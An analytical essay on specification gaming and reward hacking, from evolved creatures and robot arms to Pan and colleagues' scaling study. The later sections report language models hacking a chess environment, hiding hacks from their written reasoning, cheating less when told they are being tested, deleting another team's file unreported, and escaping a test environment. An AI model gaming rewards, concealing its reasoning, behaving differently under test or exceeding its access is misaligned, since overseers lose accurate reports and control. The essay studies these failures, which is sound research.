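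In March 2018, Lehman and colleagues published a collection of 32 anecdotes from evolutionary computing. They chose these from 90 submissions after sending a call to the field's mailing lists, and described the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Victoria Krakovna's public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, also dates from 2018 and combined existing lists with contributions from other researchers. Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues used that list to argue for more research on specifying tasks, writing that it demonstrated both "the magnitude of the problem" and the number of ways an agent can game an objective.

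The list supports the claim about variety much better than the claim about magnitude, because nobody recorded how many training runs produced no exploit. Suppose 1,000 teams train robot arms, 10% of them see an exploit, and 5% of those publish it. The list would then contain five cases. It would also contain five if exploits were ten times rarer, with only 1% of teams seeing one, but half of those teams published it.

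The published cases are not a representative sample. Researchers seldom write up this behaviour, so most lists undercount it. People also retell the funny cases, which makes the typical exploit look cleverer than it is. And an exploit has to be visible to be reported. Anyone watching a video can see a brick flip over, but a grip that relies on slightly too much simulated friction looks like an ordinary grip.

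Some entries are weak evidence even as single cases. Irpan admitted that three of the essay's stories were secondhand and had no video to support them. In June 2018, Irpan added a note asking readers to cite the original paper for any example they wanted to cite.

### The case for calling them bugs

The bug view is easier to find in researchers' habits than in essays defending it. Popov and colleagues, for example, mention the flipped brick in a single clause. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers across their field treat such surprises as obstacles to get past.

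Irpan comes closest to arguing for it. In the essay's account, reinforcement learning resembles black-box optimisation: the program learns that one action earned a reward and another didn't, and has no information about why. Irpan also called reward hacking "the exception" among failed runs. One of the essay's examples is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can move only in a vertical plane and earns reward for its forward speed. In one run it learned to travel on its back. Irpan guessed that this happened in stages:

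1. Random movement showed that falling forward earned more than standing still.
2. Once the robot fell forward consistently, a single burst of force turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more.
3. From its back, the robot could learn to push itself along more easily than it could learn to get up and run.

No step requires insight into the reward, and running properly would have earned more. The flipped brick fits this account fairly well. Popov's policy had no representation of what the designer wanted, so it could not have understood the task and ignored it.

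Irpan took faulty rewards seriously, though. Irpan complains in the essay about stories of "paperclip optimizers", hypothetical superhuman machines that pursue a trivial goal to disastrous lengths, because real examples of faulty rewards happen all the time. Irpan objects to speculating about superintelligence from a robot's handling of a brick, but also treats misspecified rewards as common and hard to avoid, which goes beyond seeing these cases as mere bugs.

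Chen Tessler of the Technion offers a more optimistic version of the bug view in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, a reply to Irpan written two years later. According to Tessler, researchers had by then tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. They had methods that learn from people's preferences for tasks without a reward function, and better ways to escape poor local optima. If Tessler is right, the early robot-arm cases belong to an immature period of the field.

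Later cases don't support this for rewards. The hand that hovered in front of an object came from a preference-learning method, and the wrong-cube stacks of 2026 came from a learned reward model. These methods remove the need to write a reward formula, but each has produced its own exploits.

Even a careful designer might not have caught the faults in advance. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. Anyone who has watched the brick turn over can easily see that its bottom face is the wrong reference point.

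### Loopholes and good solutions

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a researcher developing learning algorithms can take an agent's use of a loophole as a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to reach the stated objective. The same ingenuity is a problem for a designer who wants a stack of bricks. They compare the flipped brick with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. In their view, the two cases differ in whether the specification was right.

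They conclude that specifications have to improve as algorithms do. A very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one ends up closer to what the designer intended. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let q be the fraction of possible behaviours that exploit a loophole and k the number of behaviours the program tries. If it tries them at random, the probability of finding the exploit at least once is

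P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Behaviours tried | Chance of finding the exploit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

A designer who tested only the weak searchers would probably conclude that the reward was sound. Real training doesn't sample at random, but the effect has the same direction whenever the exploit is rare.

The argument also requires that the exploit earn more than the intended behaviour. Otherwise, a learner that searches thoroughly will find both and choose the intended one. The flipped brick does not meet this condition, since stacking earned far more over a full episode, and a better learner should have stopped flipping the brick. The near-red decoy cube does, because the reward model scored stacking the decoy from the favoured position above stacking the target, so more training on that reward makes the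 behaviour worse.

Irpan and DeepMind could both be right, because some exploits are harder to find than others. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. A weak learner finds these simple exploits first and may get stuck on them. Exploits that are hard to find but earn more reward are a danger mainly with strong learners.

In the same DeepMind essay, Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to misspecification "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", which supports the view that the cases concern specifications and not agents. One argument for this view is that very different optimisers exploit the same gap. Krcah's virtual creatures evolved by mutation and selection, and Popov's arm learned by reinforcement learning, but both exploited a score based on the height of a low point. Lehman and colleagues extend the comparison to people,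 citing Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, which describe how pressure to improve a measure corrupts it.

This view correctly identifies the source of the gap, but it doesn't establish whether a given agent will find it. A designer needs to know that before relying on an imperfect reward.

### Pan and colleagues vary the agent's strength

Testing whether exploitation grows with capability requires holding a faulty reward fixed and changing the agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in four simulated environments: highway traffic, restrictions during a COVID outbreak, insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. None had a robot arm. For each environment, they defined a true reward and one or more faulty substitutes, called proxies, then trained agents on a proxy and measured their true reward. Their main measure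 of capability was neural network size, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
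| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case is the traffic proxy that rewards average speed. The agent controls some of the cars, including one that has to join a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Some made-up figures show why that pays. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 24 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 26, and the average over all 20 cars is

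(19 × 26 + 0) / 20 = 24.7

The average speed has gone up, although one driver never reaches their destination. Pan and colleagues call this kind of change a phase transition. Above a certain network size, the agent switches to a different behaviour and the true reward drops sharply. A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had little warning of this drop.

The team tested three other ways of making an agent more capable, each in one environment. Longer training on a Riverraid proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Letting the traffic agent choose its acceleration more finely left the proxy reward roughly constant and reduced the true reward. Giving the COVID agent more accurate information about infections slightly reduced the true reward.

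Over 30 sample runs per agent, the proxy rewards usually had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, yet the agents still exploited several of these proxies. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation. Designers therefore can't rule out gaming by showing that a proxy correlates with the true reward.

The results also limit the general claim, because larger networks did not lower the true reward in four of the nine cases. With the Riverraid proxy that penalised shooting, larger networks steered better, survived longer and so scored more points in the real game. Even there, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, which let them survive without doing anything.

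The choice of "true" reward is also open to question. In the diabetes environment, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment for a patient who can't afford the treatment, using prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units, approximately. Many patients would prefer the treatment that Pan and colleagues counted as misaligned.

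The team also tested whether detectors could spot the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector scored near or below chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on at least one of five tests. One scored 0.89 on a traffic test but 0.45 on the COVID test.

Later work has studied the same pressure on learned rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues on what happens as optimisation of a proxy increases, and several proposals to reduce the risk by limiting how hard an agent optimises.

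There is less evidence for robot arms, because the reports seldom vary the learner while keeping the faulty reward. In one of Luo's runs, training harder on the highest scores sharply increased wrong-object failures and reduced successes. One would expect this from Pan's traffic results, but it is a single run.

### Whether repairs hold or the fault moves

If these cases are ordinary bugs, a fix should end the matter. Several stories told by Lehman and colleagues include what happened after the repair:

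| Task | Exploit | First repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures evolve to move over land | They grew tall and fell over | Let each creature settle before measuring its speed | The repair held |
| Video-game robots walk round walls | They wiggled up the walls | Fix the bug in the game engine | The repair held |
| Networks learn which food is safe | They alternated between eating and refusing | Randomise the order of the food | The repair held |
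| Creatures evolve to jump | They grew into tall towers | Measure the lowest block, not the centre of gravity | They flipped over without jumping |
| Digital organisms must not replicate faster | They stopped replicating during the test | Give the test the same inputs as normal life | Some still passed by chance |
| Carbon atoms settle into low-energy structures | All the atoms occupied one point | Forbid atoms to overlap | The program broke another physical law |

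Krcah's flipping creatures, whose faulty score resembles the one in the Lego case, show that such a score can itself be a repair.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how well digital organisms withstood harmful mutations, so he tried to remove every mutation that made them replicate faster. His program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating.

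Ofria then varied the test inputs to match normal conditions. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication, but only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria finally fixed the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

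In these examples, the first repairs worked when they removed what the exploit depended on, such as a predictable order or an error in the physics. They failed when they replaced one indirect measurement with another, or ruled out one bad outcome but left similar ones possible. Six stories from a collection of highlights can't establish a rule, but the pattern matches the Lego case, where a reference point at the brick's centre would still let a long brick pass by standing on end.

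In a story Irpan heard, a researcher rewarded a simulated robotic hand for how far a nail went into a hole, hoping the hand would use a hammer. It punched the nail in instead. After the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

In the other, an arm had to reach a point above a table. The designer had defined that point relative to the table but had not anchored the table to the floor. The arm learned to knock the table over, which moved the target next to the end of the arm. Defining the target relative to the table is also one possible repair for the FetchPush case, but it can fail in the same way if the table is free to move.

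The repair that finally works is often a single line of code, but a designer's first repair fixes the fault less often. This fits the bug view, since programmers also need several attempts to fix ordinary bugs. However, an ordinary bug doesn't change in response to a patch, whereas a learner searches the new specification as thoroughly as it searched the old one.

### Whether exploits survive on real robots

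Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator faults are relevant outside a simulator, though they don't test this experimentally. They give the example of a traffic management system whose designers wrongly assume that the road network's software has no security holes. A sufficiently clever agent could find one.

In the hardware evidence, whether an exploit carries over to a real robot depends on what it relies on. Grasps that depend on unrealistic friction often fail on real hands, but the habit of opening the wrong drawer carried over to a real arm. The drawer failure doesn't require a physics error, because the reward model scored the outcome incorrectly and a real drawer opens the same way as a simulated one.

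These cases can be sorted by whether the behaviour would still satisfy the specification in a perfect simulator. Turning over a real brick raises its bottom face, so it would still increase a reward based on that face's height. Moving a real table on wheels could also carry a block to its target. But a simulated creature that draws energy from a collision error would stop moving without that error.

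Search can also exploit physical effects that a designer didn't anticipate, even without a simulator bug. Irpan mentions an example that isn't gaming, since the result did its job: an experiment that evolved an electronic circuit in silicon. The finished design needed a logic gate that was connected to nothing else, presumably because the gate physically affected its neighbours in a way that a wiring diagram doesn't show.

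*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon built a MuJoCo copy of a foot-pedal bin to learn how a four-legged robot could step on the pedal and throw away cans. When a model builds its own practice scene, a false assumption about what can move may come from the model rather than an engineer.

### Language models that can describe the test

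Most of the evidence about gaming by capable agents now comes from language models. In one experiment, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

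The behaviour alone doesn't prove that a system understands what it is doing, because random mutation and selection have produced something very like the chess hack. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolution. In one experiment, it scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct answers in some text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave every candidate perfect marks.

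What the language models add is a written account of their reasoning. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon:

- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
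- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the second figure tracks the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the rate of hack-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused that language to decline.

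At the start of that run, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its hacks in its reasoning. This is the main difference from the brick-flipping arm, which had no way to represent the flip as a shortcut and whose designers could learn about it only from the reward formula and the video. The Google model often described the shortcut in words and took it anyway. That doesn't establish a motive, but it means the hacks can't be dismissed as bugs on the grounds that the system had no information about the designer's intent.

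Recent tests don't show cheating rising steadily with capability. The security company Gray Swan published a comparison in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, which repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it. The rates come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

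| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Two of the strongest public models were among those that cheated least, but in the chess experiment the newer model cheated more. Neither comparison shows the effect of capability alone, because the developers also trained their models differently. The Gray Swan results suggest that training can greatly reduce cheating, at least in situations that resemble the test.

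In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The blogger called the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison covers one task. Fable 5.2 also exploited a known weakness in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

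Ofria's organisms also behaved differently under test, so the change in behaviour doesn't by itself require understanding. But they evolved this behaviour over generations of selection under one particular test, whereas Fable 5.2 responded to a single sentence in its instructions. A designer can usually learn what a robot arm's policy does by running it and watching. If a model responds to signs of testing, however, the test may show a lower rate of specification gaming than ordinary use would.

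Gaming by language models may also spread beyond the task that taught it. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about more serious settings. InternetUA mentions two pieces of evidence for this. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misconduct. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Popov's arm could not generalise in this way, because it controlled only the speeds of nine joints and handled only two bricks.
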